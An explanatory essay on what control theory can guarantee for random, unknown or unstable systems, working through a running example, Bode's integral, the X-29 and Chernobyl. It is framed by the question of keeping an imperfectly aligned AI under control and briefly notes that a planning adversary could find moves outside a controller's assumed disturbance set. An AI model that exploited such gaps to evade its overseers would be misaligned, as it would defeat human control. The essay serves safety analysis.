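# What control theory can and cannot guarantee for random, unknown and more capable systems, including advanced AI

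## Feedback, randomness and what counts as a guarantee

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a changing system behave as someone wants by choosing its inputs. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell gave the subject an early mathematical basis by analyzing governors, the spinning devices that kept engines at a steady speed. Engineers now use control theory in autopilots, chemical plants, power grids and robots. Much of the theory consists of guarantees that a given controller will keep a system behaving as intended if the system obeys certain equations and the disturbances stay within certain limits. Other theorems prove that under certain conditions no controller can succeed.

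People now ask which of these theorems apply to AI, because alignment (getting an AI system to act on the values its developers intend) may be imperfect. *Position* (2026) argues that people must still be able to govern an imperfectly aligned system. *Out of Control* (2025) proposes formal control theory as a toolkit for keeping AI systems safe.

### The parts of a feedback loop

When a boiler heats a room, the room is the controlled system, which engineers call the plant. The input is the heat from the boiler. The controller is whatever chooses the input, and it can be a device, a program, a person or an institution. A disturbance is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as a cold night or an open window. The plant's state is a set of variables that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines what the plant does next. A rough model uses only the air temperature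 as the state, and a better one adds the temperature of the walls.

A boiler on a timer works in open loop because it heats from six to eight in the morning however warm the room already is. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the target and switching the boiler on or off, so the effect of each action influences the next. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the next state as a function f of the present state x, the input u and the disturbance w, and a controller as a rule that turns measurements into inputs.

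One small system will serve as the example throughout:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the deviation from the target and w is the disturbance. The deviation doubles at every step unless u corrects it. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter study the same system with a growth factor λ > 1 in place of 2.

Without correction, a single disturbance of 0.01 leaves a deviation of 0.01, which grows to about 10 after ten more steps and to more than 10,000 after twenty. Planning the inputs in advance does not prevent this. If two runs use the same schedule of inputs and differ only by 0.02 in the first disturbance, the gap between them doubles at every step, so the deviation in at least one of them must grow without bound. An open-loop controller cannot adjust its inputs to the run it is in, because it does not measure the state.

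Feedback makes the problem easy, at least if the controller can measure x exactly and apply a correction of any size. Setting u(t) = −2x(t) cancels the doubling and leaves x(t+1) = w(t). If w never exceeds 0.5 in size, neither does the deviation from then on. Bounded disturbances therefore give bounded errors, which is how the *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, describes stabilisation.

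Feedback may also cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system (Åström, 2020, *Feedback Fundamentals*). The example shows both problems. With u = −3.5x, the controller overcorrects, and a deviation of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. If the sensor reads x with an error v, the rule u = −2x adds −2v to the next state.

### Regulating a variable and staying in a safe set

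*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines stability as driving a system to a point or a set, and safety as never leaving a safe set. For example, holding a room at 20 degrees is a stability problem, and making sure its pipes never freeze is a safety problem. The paper connects this distinction to an older one in computer science between liveness (something good eventually happens) and safety (nothing bad happens). A set that the system never leaves once inside is called invariant, and a proof of safety is usually a proof that some set is invariant.

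Regulation and safety can each hold without the other. A heating system that shoots up to 60 degrees before settling at 20 regulates the temperature in the end, but it endangers anyone in the room. In a mild climate, an unheated house is safe from frozen pipes but never reaches 20 degrees. Both properties require a specification, a precise statement of which states or behaviours are acceptable. Some arguments about AI use "control" more broadly, to cover setting goals as well as reaching them.

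### What "non-deterministic" can mean

The disturbance w can stand for several kinds of ignorance, and a theorem about one kind may fail for another.

The value of w can be random with known odds. If it is drawn independently at each step from a bell curve of known width, an engineer cannot predict the next value but can calculate how often w will exceed any given level.

The disturbance w can also be unknown but bounded. The engineer then knows only that w stays between, say, −0.5 and 0.5, and has no probabilities for its values. Sahai and Mitter set up their problem this way and require stability under every sequence of disturbances within the bound, including one that always pushes in the worst direction.

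The engineer may also not know the law of the system itself. The growth factor, for example, might be some unmeasured number instead of 2. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* goes further and lets the whole function f be unknown, apart from a limit on how steeply it varies. Such a system may involve no chance, and observing it can reduce the engineer's ignorance, whereas observing a fair coin doesn't help predict the next toss. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) treats an intermediate case, in which the engineer knows f and the range of the disturbances but must learn about their probabilities from a finite sample.

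Finally, even a deterministic system with known equations can be chaotic, so that tiny errors in measuring its current state grow until long-range forecasts are useless.

### What "more complex than the controller" can mean

People often say that a simple controller cannot manage a more complex system. Whether that is true depends on what they are counting.

They may be counting dimensions, the number of variables in the state. By that measure the controlled system is nearly always more complex than its controller, but often this does not matter. A thermostat with one switch can hold the temperature of the air in a room, despite the air's enormous number of molecules, because temperature is the only variable in the specification.

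They may mean variety. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, used the word for the number of distinguishable states or actions, often expressed as a base-2 logarithm. A switch that is either on or off has a variety of two, or one bit. A system with more dimensions can have less variety. Ten light switches have ten dimensions and 1,024 joint settings, while a dial with 5,000 marked positions has one dimension and 5,000 settings.

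Or they may mean the ability to plan. A chess program on a phone has the same board and kinds of move as its human opponent, and it wins because it looks further ahead. Control theory has a partial counterpart. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) poses safety as a game between the controller and an adversarial disturbance. But the adversary is a mathematical device for finding the worst case, and its moves come from a set that the engineer has estimated. If the estimate is too narrow, the guarantee can fail. A system that really plans might find moves outside the set, which is a harder problem than many dimensions or much variety.

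### Ranking the guarantees

"The system is safe" can mean any of the following, from the strongest promise to the weakest.

1. Worst case: the state stays in a stated region for every disturbance and every system in a stated set.
2. Probability one, for all time: exceptions are conceivable, but their total probability is zero, like that of a fair coin landing tails for ever.
3. Bounded on average: some mean, such as the mean of x², stays below a fixed level at every future step, though a single run may stray far.
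4. Finite horizon: failure within a stated time has at most a stated probability. What happens afterwards is left open.

The running example shows how much these guarantees can differ. If w follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the controller cancels the doubling, the mean of x² is exactly 1 at every step, which is a guarantee of the third kind. But no controller can keep x between −1 and 1 for ever. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) analyses the system that remains after the doubling is cancelled, and finds that even the best input leaves at least a 30 per cent chance of x leaving that interval at each step.

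Widening the interval makes an exit much less likely at each step, but one still happens eventually. With an interval from −6 to 6, the chance of leaving is about two in a billion per step, so at one step a second the first exit comes after about sixteen years on average. Cosner and colleagues therefore work with the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. This gives a finite-horizon guarantee, which is enough for many machines.

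The third kind of guarantee implies the fourth if the region is large enough. If the mean of x² is at most 1 at every step, the chance that |x| is at least 100 at any given step is at most 1 in 10,000, so the chance that this happens at least once in a hundred steps is at most 1 in 100. The fourth kind does not imply the third, because a system can stay in the region for a hundred steps and then grow without bound.

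The third kind also comes in different strengths. In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) replace x² with the size of x raised to a power η. A larger η gives more weight to rare, large excursions, so a bound for η = 4 implies one for η = 2, but not the other way round. The requirement approaches stability with probability one as η grows without limit, and as η shrinks to zero it becomes a bound on the mean logarithm of the deviation, the weakest sense of stability they consider.

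The gap at the top of the ranking is narrower than it looks. Wu and colleagues consider a known, continuous system with a closed, bounded safe region and independent disturbances that can fall near any point of a closed, bounded set. They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. Intuitively, without such a set, every state has some sequence of disturbances that leads out of the region. Because the region is closed and bounded, the chance of such a sequence cannot be arbitrarily small, so over infinite time one is bound to happen.

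Suppose w is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The rule u = −2x then keeps the system between −0.5 and 0.5 for ever, even in the worst case. If the region is shrunk to run from −0.4 to 0.4, even the best input leaves a 20 per cent chance of exit at each step. The chance of staying inside for ten steps is about 11 per cent, and the chance of staying inside for ever is zero. So even a promise of 90 per cent safety for all time needs a worst-case guarantee for some part of the region. When the probabilities are estimated from samples, the sample may be unrepresentative, so Wu and colleagues certify a safety probability of at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ.

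*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly different ranking from the list above. It puts hard constraints first, then constraints that hold with a stated probability, and finally soft constraints, which include limits on an average. That average is taken over a task of fixed length. The limit on an average ranks higher in our list because it must hold forever.

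Cosner and colleagues argue that always designing for the worst case makes machines needlessly cautious, because adversarial disturbances are uncommon in practice. This argument is reasonable for gusts of wind, but much weaker if the disturbance comes from something that plans.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

Guo considers the system y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1), where y is the measured output, f is unknown, and the noise w is unknown but bounded. A number L limits how steeply f can vary over long distances. Guo proves that if L is at least 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, then for every feedback law and every starting point, some permitted f makes the output unbounded.

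The theorem rules out a single feedback law, chosen without knowing f, that works for the whole class of systems. Every such law fails on some system in the class, but different laws may fail on different systems. The obstacle is the designer's ignorance of f, since anyone who knows f can control any system in the class by setting u = −f(y), which leaves only the bounded noise.

The claim that no controller works for a given system is stronger. It holds, for example, in the running example with no disturbance if the controller can push by at most 1 and the deviation starts at x = 2. The next deviation is then at least 3, the one after that at least 5, and the next at least 9. More knowledge or intelligence would not let the controller stop this growth, but a stronger actuator would.

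Some theorems are closer to the weaker claim even though they look like the stronger one. Guo also treats a system y(t+1) = θf(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1), in which the noise w follows a bell curve, f is a known function whose size grows like |y|^b, and θ is an unknown number also drawn from a bell curve. If b is 4 or more, every feedback law lets the output grow without bound with positive probability, though the theorem does not claim that this is certain. This looks like the stronger claim because a single system defeats every controller. It is closer to the weaker one because the system's description includes the random choice of θ, and a controller given the value of θ could cancel the term θf(y(t)).

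It also matters which controllers a theorem covers. Suppose that in the running example the sign of the input's effect is unknown, so that the state becomes either 2x + u + w or 2x − u + w, with w at most 0.5 in size. No rule of the form u = −kx, with k fixed, stabilises both versions. A controller with a memory can stabilise either one by applying u = 1 once, observing which way the state moves, and using the right sign from then on. An impossibility proof for fixed rules would therefore not rule out controllers that learn. Guo's theorems do cover controllers that learn, because they allow a feedback law to be any function of everything observed so far. However, they do not show how common the systems that defeat a given feedback law are, and they may not apply if an engineer can narrow down f in advance.

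## What can be guaranteed when the system is known exactly

An engineer who knows a system's equations escapes the obstacle in Guo's theorems and can prove a great deal. The strongest results concern linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state variables and the inputs:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is a list of n numbers, the matrix A describes how the system moves without input, and B describes where the input acts. The running example is the case n = 1, with A = 2 and B = 1. Few real systems are exactly linear, but many are nearly linear close to an operating point. Engineers therefore often design for the linear approximation, which gives guarantees near that point.

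### Controllability and observability

A linear system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Some systems fail this test even though the input affects every variable. Take two copies of the running example that share one input:

x₁(t+1) = 2x₁(t) + u(t) and x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t) + u(t)

The input cancels out of the difference x₁ − x₂, so the difference doubles at every step whatever the controller does. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) gives a mechanical version with two identical pendulums on one cart.

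If the second copy triples instead of doubling, one input can control both. From x₁ = x₂ = 1, an input of −5 moves them to −3 and −2, and an input of 6 then brings both to zero.

The general test puts the columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in a matrix. The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning its columns point in n independent directions. Course notes from Purdue University explain that in a system that moves in steps, B is the effect of the latest input, AB is the effect of the one before it, and so on. For the two doubling copies, the columns are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which point the same way, so the rank is 1. For the doubling and tripling pair, they are (1, 1) and (2, 3), and the rank is 2.

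Observability is the matching property for sensors. A system is observable if a record of its inputs and measurements over some interval determines its state. When the measurement is Cx, the matrix formed by stacking C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ must again have rank n. If a sensor on the two doubling copies measures only the sum x₁ + x₂, and they start at 1 and −1, the reading stays at zero while both grow in magnitude without limit. By contrast, in an example from Åström and Murray's book, a drug moves between blood and tissue, and blood samples are enough to work out the concentration in the tissue as long as some of the drug flows back into the blood.

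Both tests give only a yes or a no, and a system that passes can still be impractical to control or observe. If the growth factors of the two copies are 2 and 2.01, the pair passes the controllability test, but bringing it from (1, −1) to zero in two steps takes an input of about 800 followed by one of about −1,600. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, describe a similar problem with observability. The angle of a pendulum balanced on a cart can in principle be determined from the cart's position, but any method of estimating it this way may have to amplify errors at some frequencies about a hundredfold. They advise putting a sensor on the pendulum.

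### Choosing the closed-loop behaviour

With the rule u = −kx and no disturbance, the running example becomes x(t+1) = (2 − k)x(t). The engineer can set the factor 2 − k to any value by choosing the gain k. A gain of 1.5 halves the deviation at each step.

Systems with more variables have several such factors, the eigenvalues of the closed loop, and the system is stable if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. Åström and Murray's book includes a theorem that if a system is controllable, the engineer can give the closed loop any desired eigenvalues by choosing K in the rule u = −Kx. In one of their examples, the controller holds the number of lynxes at about 30 by adjusting only the food supply of the hares they eat.

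The theorem assumes the controller measures every state variable. If it can't, but the system is observable, an engineer can add an observer. This is a program that runs a model of the system alongside the real one and corrects the model's state whenever its predictions differ from the measurements. The theorem also places no limit on the size of the inputs. In Åström and Murray's steering example, making the car respond twice as fast requires four times the initial steering angle.

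Finally, the theorem assumes an accurate model, but feedback can tolerate some error. Suppose the engineer estimates a growth factor of 2 and chooses k = 1.5, but the true growth factor is a. The closed-loop factor is then a − 1.5, which has magnitude less than 1 whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. The true growth factor can therefore be up to 25 per cent higher than the estimate before the loop fails.

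### Lyapunov functions as proofs of stability

A Lyapunov function can show that a system will settle at a target from every starting point, not only from those tried in a simulation. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The system loses V much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction, so it has to settle.

For the running example with gain 1.5, V = x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step divides it by four. Unlike the eigenvalue, it also proves stability when the growth factor changes from step to step within the range 0.6 to 2.4. The magnitude of x then shrinks by at least 10 per cent each step, and V by at least 19 per cent. This matters more with several variables, because a system that switches between two sets of equations can grow without bound even if each set is stable on its own. A single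 Lyapunov function that decreases under both sets rules that out.

Lyapunov functions also provide the invariant sets that safety proofs depend on. If the disturbance w never exceeds 0.5 in size, the rule u = −1.5x keeps the next deviation to at most 0.5|x| + 0.5. A state between −1 and 1 therefore stays there under every permitted disturbance, which is a worst-case guarantee.

Every stable linear system has a Lyapunov function, and Åström and Murray give a formula for one. In the running example, the discrete version of their formula adds the squares of the current and all future deviations. With gain 1.5 the sum is x²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...), or 4x²/3. It falls at each step because its first term drops out. There is no such general method for nonlinear systems, and finding a Lyapunov function can be the hardest part of the work. Checking a proposed one is usually easier.

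### Integral action

Now let w be 1 at every step, like a steady wind. With u = −1.5x, the running example becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 1, which settles at x = 2. The loop is stable, but it leaves a permanent error.

A higher gain k shrinks this error, which is 1/(k − 1), but the loop is stable only if k is less than 3, so the error always exceeds 0.5. The engineer could measure the wind and subtract it, but that requires another sensor and an exact calibration.

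Integral action does the job without either. The controller keeps a running total z of past deviations and adds a term that depends on it:

u(t) = −1.5x(t) − 0.1z(t), with z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t)

If x and z both start at 0, the deviation rises to 1.65 after three steps, falls to about 0.23 after ten, and then approaches zero. The total settles at 10, so the extra term settles at −1 and cancels the wind.

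Åström gives a short proof that this works for both linear and nonlinear systems. If the closed loop settles, the running total must have stopped changing, and it stops changing only when the error is zero. The controller works without information about the size of the disturbance or the exact growth factor. But the disturbance must be constant, because the running total acts as a model of a constant disturbance (an example of the internal model principle). A steadily strengthening wind would still leave an error.

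Integral action leaves less room for error in the model. With the extra term, the loop tolerates growth factors only up to 2.4, down from 2.5. If the 0.1 is raised to 0.5 or more, the loop is no longer stable even for a growth factor of 2.

### Margins for a wrong model

Engineers usually describe such tolerances with two numbers. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response can be stronger than planned before the loop becomes unstable. There may also be a limit on how weak the response can be. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where a signal travels around the loop and returns at its original size. A standard military requirement for aircraft is a gain margin of two (6 decibels) and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

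One popular design method, the linear-quadratic regulator, guarantees some stability margins. It minimises a total penalty, usually the sum over time of squared deviations plus a weight times squared inputs. In continuous time, with one input and a perfect measurement of the whole state, the loop stays stable if the input acts with any strength above half of what was planned. It also has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

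These margins shrink when the controller acts in steps. In the running example, the optimal gain is close to 2 when the objective penalizes inputs lightly and close to 1.5 when it penalizes them heavily. With a gain of 1.5, the loop is stable if the actuator has between two-thirds and twice its planned strength. With a gain of 2, the range is from half to one and a half times the planned strength. The gain margin can't be infinite here because a strong enough correction overshoots before the controller can act again. Even in continuous time, the margins can vanish if the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

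In robust control, the engineer specifies how wrong the model may be and then looks for a controller that works for every system within that error. The basic tool is the small-gain condition. Suppose the true growth factor in the running example is 2 + δ. The extra term δx then acts like a disturbance that the system produces itself, so a deviation of size 1 causes a disturbance of size |δ|. With a gain of 1.5, a disturbance of size 1 causes a deviation of at most 2 in the long run, so a disturbance of size |δ| causes one of at most 2|δ|. If 2|δ| is less than 1, the effect shrinks each time around the loop and the system is stable.

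This argument covers growth factors from 1.5 to 2.5, a narrower range than the 0.5 to 2.5 found earlier, but it also applies when δ varies over time or when the unknown part is nonlinear or has its own memory. With a gain of 2, a disturbance of size 1 causes a deviation of only 1, so the condition allows any |δ| below 1. The higher gain therefore tolerates a larger error in the growth factor, although the lower gain is safer if the actuator is stronger than planned. Åström states the condition at each frequency for relative errors in the model, and also requires the unmodelled part to be stable.

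### Bode's integral

Engineers need margins because the model might be wrong, but some systems leave little room for margins even when the model is perfect. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found the basic result in the 1940s while working on amplifiers.

The result concerns the sensitivity function S = 1/(1 + L), where L describes what happens to a signal that goes once around the loop. If the sensor has an error that oscillates with size 1 at some frequency, its reading oscillates with size |S| at that frequency once the loop has settled. Feedback reduces the oscillation where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. The largest value of |S| also measures fragility, because its reciprocal is the distance between the loop and the edge of instability on the diagram that engineers use to judge stability.

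In a system that moves in steps, a frequency is an angle θ between 0, for a constant signal, and π, for one that changes sign at every step. Engineers represent it by the complex number z = e^(iθ), which lies on a circle of radius 1. The running example with gain k has

S = (z − 2)/(z − 2 + k)

With k = 1.5, S is (z − 2)/(z − 0.5). Every point on the unit circle is exactly twice as far from 2 as from 0.5, so |S| is 2 at all frequencies. With k = 2, S is (z − 2)/z, and |S| rises from 1 for constant errors to 3 for errors that alternate in sign. The higher gain handles slow errors better but fast errors worse.

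The average of ln|S| over all frequencies is the same in both cases, ln 2, or about 0.69. A more elaborate linear controller cannot lower it. Write the controller as a ratio N(z)/D(z) of two polynomials, where D has a leading coefficient of 1 and at least as high a degree as N. Then

S = (z − 2)D(z) / [(z − 2)D(z) + N(z)]

The top and bottom have the same degree and a leading coefficient of 1, so each is a product of terms of the form z − r. By a standard result, the average of ln|z − r| around the circle is 0 if r lies inside or on the circle, and ln|r| if it lies outside. If the closed loop is stable, all the roots of the bottom lie inside, so the bottom contributes nothing. On the top, the term z − 2 contributes ln 2. The roots of D contribute nothing if the controller is itself stable, so the average is ln 2 for every such stabilising linear controller. If the controller is unstable,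 the roots of D contribute a positive amount and the average is higher. Seron and colleagues prove that in general the average is the sum of the logarithms of all the unstable growth factors in the loop.

Therefore, no linear controller for the running example can keep |S| below 2 at every frequency, so a gain of 1.5 achieves the lowest possible peak. Lowering |S| at some frequencies raises it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. The integral action described above reduces |S| to zero for constant errors, but it raises the peak from 2 to about 2.9, which occurs for oscillations with a period of about 15 steps.

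Seron and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest possible peak. If a designer wants |S| to be at most 0.1 over the lowest quarter of the frequencies, the peak must be at least 5.4. For the lowest half, it must be at least 40.

A similar law holds in continuous time, where each deviation that grows like e^(pt) contributes p. *Fundamental Limits (II)* (Zheng, 2022) states that the integral of ln|S| over all frequencies equals π times the sum of these growth rates, if the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies. For a stable system the integral is zero, so improvements and deteriorations balance exactly.

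If the condition about high frequencies isn't met, the integral can be negative, which means that feedback brings a net improvement. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) works through an example in which the loop gain falls off more slowly than the condition requires. This explains how a continuous-time linear-quadratic regulator can keep |S| at or below 1 at every frequency, even when it controls an unstable system. But this assumes that sensors and actuators keep responding as predicted at arbitrarily high frequencies, which real ones don't.

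### The X-29 and the X-59

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, made this point in a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*. In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls the integral of ln|S| "dirt" and compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. Some theorists had replied that the dirt could be spread in an arbitrarily thin layer over infinitely many high frequencies. Stein says hardware rules this out, because above some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, no one can predict the loop's response well enough to shape it. Nearly all of the dirt therefore has to stay below that frequency.

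Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so whenever the nose pitched up, the lift pushed it up further. The designers wanted a little instability at supersonic speeds, where it improves performance. At subsonic speeds the lift moves forward, which made the aircraft so unstable that deviations grew at a rate of up to 6 per second, fast enough to double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

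Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and wanted good performance up to 3. He then assumed the most favourable simple shape for |S|, which rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches a peak M at 3, stays at M until 40, and equals 1 beyond that. The integral of ln|S| for this shape is 40 ln M − 3, which must equal 6π by Bode's law. The peak is therefore e^((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.73, which Stein rounds to 1.75. When he worked out a loop that engineers could build with nearly this shape, its phase margin was 35 degrees, below the specified 45.

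Several design teams had already spent a long time looking for a controller that met the specification, and had argued over who was making a mistake, but none of them found one. The X-29 flew with a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident. Stein's rule of thumb for later aircraft is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, whereas for the X-29 it was less than seven times.

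NASA returned to the calculation in 2025 because it had a similar problem with the X-59, an aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer first checked Stein's numbers against detailed models of the X-29. Stein's bandwidth figure of 40 was right, but he wrongly attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers. Grauer traces it to the actuators, which limited the bandwidth to about 25, and to a part of the control law that raised it to 40. So the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, although Stein had said it did not.

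Stein's calculation doesn't prove that 45 degrees was out of reach, because a given peak of |S| guarantees only a minimum phase margin, and the actual margin can be larger. One of Grauer's X-29 models has a peak of 1.8 and a phase margin of exactly 45 degrees. A similar calculation by Åström, who arrives at 36 degrees and calls the specification impossible, doesn't prove it either. Still, in the most unstable flight condition that Grauer modelled, the phase margin was about 35 degrees, as Stein had calculated, with both the main and the backup control system.

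The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a growth rate of up to 3.1 per second, but its airframe starts to bend at about half the frequency. When Grauer estimated the available bandwidth from the hardware alone, Stein's formula underestimated the peaks found in 203 detailed models of the aircraft. The peaks in those models, however, made the X-59 look worse than it was, because its actual gain and phase margins were acceptable. NASA had by then replaced the general military requirements with lower ones suited to the aircraft's mission. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. The imprecision comes from the assumed shape of |S| and the estimated bandwidth. Bode's law itself held in the X-29 model to every decimal place that Grauer reports.

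The same trade-off limits people who balance sticks. A shorter stick falls faster, and the smallest possible peak of |S| grows exponentially with the delay in the loop. Åström calculates that someone with a reaction lag of 0.07 seconds can reliably balance a stick of about half a metre or longer. A camera-based controller with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance one of about four centimetres.

### Actuator limits and the point of no return

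In the running example with no disturbance, a controller that can push by at most 1 can't stop a deviation of 2 from growing. The largest deviation it can keep from growing is exactly 1. From a deviation of x, the best possible correction leaves 2|x| − 1, which is larger than |x| whenever |x| is larger than 1. The excess over 1 doubles at each step, so a deviation of 1.01 passes 11 after ten steps. At exactly 1, the controller can hold the system in place if it keeps pushing at full strength, but it can't bring the deviation back to zero. Below 1, even the simple rule u = −1.5x, cut off at ±1, brings it back to zero.

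No controller, linear or not, can therefore bring the system back once it passes the limit of 1. The more unstable the system, the lower this limit is. It would be 10 with a growth factor of 1.1 and 0.5 with a growth factor of 3.

Disturbances shrink the range of states that can be guaranteed. If w can take any value up to 0.5 in size, the controller must keep half its strength in reserve, and only states between −0.5 and 0.5 have a worst-case guarantee. Cancelling a constant disturbance of 1 would take the actuator's full strength. The integral controller described earlier removes such a disturbance only because its actuator has no limit, and its input reaches about −2.7 along the way.

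Stein shows that no controller with a limited input can stabilise an unstable linear system from every starting point. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have the same effect as limits on how far it can move. In his simulation of the X-29 with a rate limit, the aircraft responded normally to small commands, but beyond a certain size, a slightly larger command made it diverge.

A similar failure destroyed a prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable aircraft, as it landed in February 1989. The official explanation was an unstable oscillation with the actuators at their limits. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign solved the problem.

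Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl accident the same way, though he warns that his account is simplified. At low power the reactor was unstable because more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. The operators had withdrawn all but six to eight of the control rods, although the rules required at least 30. When the power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted the available rods at their maximum speed, which was too slow. Stein estimates the growth rate at 1.5 to 2 per second, about a third of the X-29's. A controller with enough strength and speed in reserve could have handled that. The danger of an unstable system depends on both its growth rate and how much control is left when the growth begins.

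The operators had also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down in time. All the theorems in this section assume that the controller keeps running and does what its equations prescribe. Stein reports that even the best electronic equipment of his day failed about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so engineers build several copies and take a majority vote of their outputs. The vote is still correct after f failures if there are 2f + 1 copies. Voting does not protect against a design error that all the copies share, so the X-29 carried three digital channels and three analog backups of a different design.

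### What each guarantee assumes

- Controllability and observability: the system is linear and its matrices are known. The tests ignore the size of the inputs, noise and the time available.
- Free choice of the closed-loop eigenvalues: the system is controllable, the model is accurate, the controller measures or can reconstruct the whole state, and the inputs have no limit.
- Stability proved by a Lyapunov function: V decreases at every step, under the true equations, from every state in the region that the proof covers.
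- Zero error from integral action: the disturbance and the target are constant, the sensor has no constant error, the closed loop settles, and the actuator is strong enough to cancel the disturbance.
- Linear-quadratic margins (one-half to infinity, and 60 degrees): the system is linear with one input, time is continuous, and the controller measures the whole state without noise.
- Small-gain stability: the nominal loop is stable, the unmodelled part is stable, and the engineer has a correct upper limit on its size.
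- Bode's integral, which is a limit on performance: the system and the controller are linear with fixed coefficients, the closed loop is stable, and the loop's response has at least one step of delay or, in continuous time, falls off fast enough at high frequencies.
- The point of no return at |x| = 1: the growth factor is 2, the input is at most 1 in size, and no disturbance happens to push the state back.

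## Random disturbances: from certainty to probability

Engineers usually model noise with a bell curve, which sets no limit on the size of a disturbance, so they cannot hold enough control in reserve for the worst case. They can still make guarantees about average behavior and about behavior over a limited period.

### Leaving a bounded region

Suppose the running example uses the rule u = −2x, the noise follows a standard bell curve, and deviations up to 3 are acceptable. The chance of exceeding 3 is 0.27 per cent at each step, so after 257 steps the system is more likely than not to have exceeded it at least once. At one step a second, that takes about four minutes, which matters to an operator who must avoid even a single deviation above 3. An operator who cares about the average error can leave the system running indefinitely, because the mean of x² stays at 1.

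A better controller would not help, because zero is already the best point to aim for. More generally, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) state in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that, over infinite time, unbounded disturbances drive a system out of any bounded set with probability one. Eventually, one disturbance is large enough to push the system out in a single step.

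This result requires the set to be bounded. If x only has to stay below 3, a controller with unlimited inputs can keep moving x away from the limit. If it aims for 0, then −1, then −2, and so on, the chance that x ever exceeds 3 is only about 0.14 per cent, though x drifts towards minus infinity. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) say that unbounded noise makes endless safety impossible, but they omit the condition that the set is bounded, which makes the claim too broad.

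### Limited actuators and permanent escape

So far a large disturbance has done no lasting harm, because the next input cancels it. With a limited actuator, a large disturbance can move the system so far that the actuator can't bring it back. If the actuator can push by at most 5, this happens when the deviation exceeds 5.

With noise, every step has at least about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of ending with a deviation of 5 or more, whatever the input. From exactly 5, a full-strength push only holds the deviation in place on average, and the chance that it then grows without limit is at least one half. From 6, that chance is at least 96 per cent. Every step therefore has at least a 1 in 3.5 million chance of starting a permanent escape, and because this minimum does not shrink over time, the escape eventually happens with probability one.

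The average time to escape depends heavily on the actuator's limit. Suppose the controller uses u = −2x, cut off at that limit, and takes one step a second. The average time is about 19 hours with a limit of 5 and nearly seven billion years with a limit of 10. For the stronger actuator, the certainty of escape has no practical importance if the noise follows the bell curve. But this assumption is hard to check for disturbances so rare that nobody has observed one. If each step also carried a one-in-a-million chance of a shock of size 20, the stronger actuator's average time would fall to about twelve days.

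The guarantee on the average also fails, because almost every run eventually diverges and the mean of x² therefore grows without bound. *Mean-square boundedness of stochastic networked control systems with bounded control inputs* (2010) credits Nair and Evans with the general argument that limited inputs cannot keep the mean square of an unstable linear system bounded from every starting point.

This result depends on the growth factor. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Attaining mean square boundedness of a marginally stable stochastic linear system*, study systems that don't grow by themselves, such as x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t). Here a limited actuator can keep the mean of x² bounded forever if it can push by more than the average size of the noise, about 0.8 for the standard bell curve. Far from the target, the controller removes more at each step than the noise adds on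 average, so the deviation tends to shrink. In the doubling system, by contrast, the growth increases with the deviation and eventually exceeds any fixed push. The proof also requires independent disturbances with a bounded fourth moment, which rules out noise with very heavy tails.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers often enforce safety with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside it, so it measures the remaining margin. For a system that moves in steps without noise, the controller must choose an input that satisfies

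h(next state) ≥ α h(present state)

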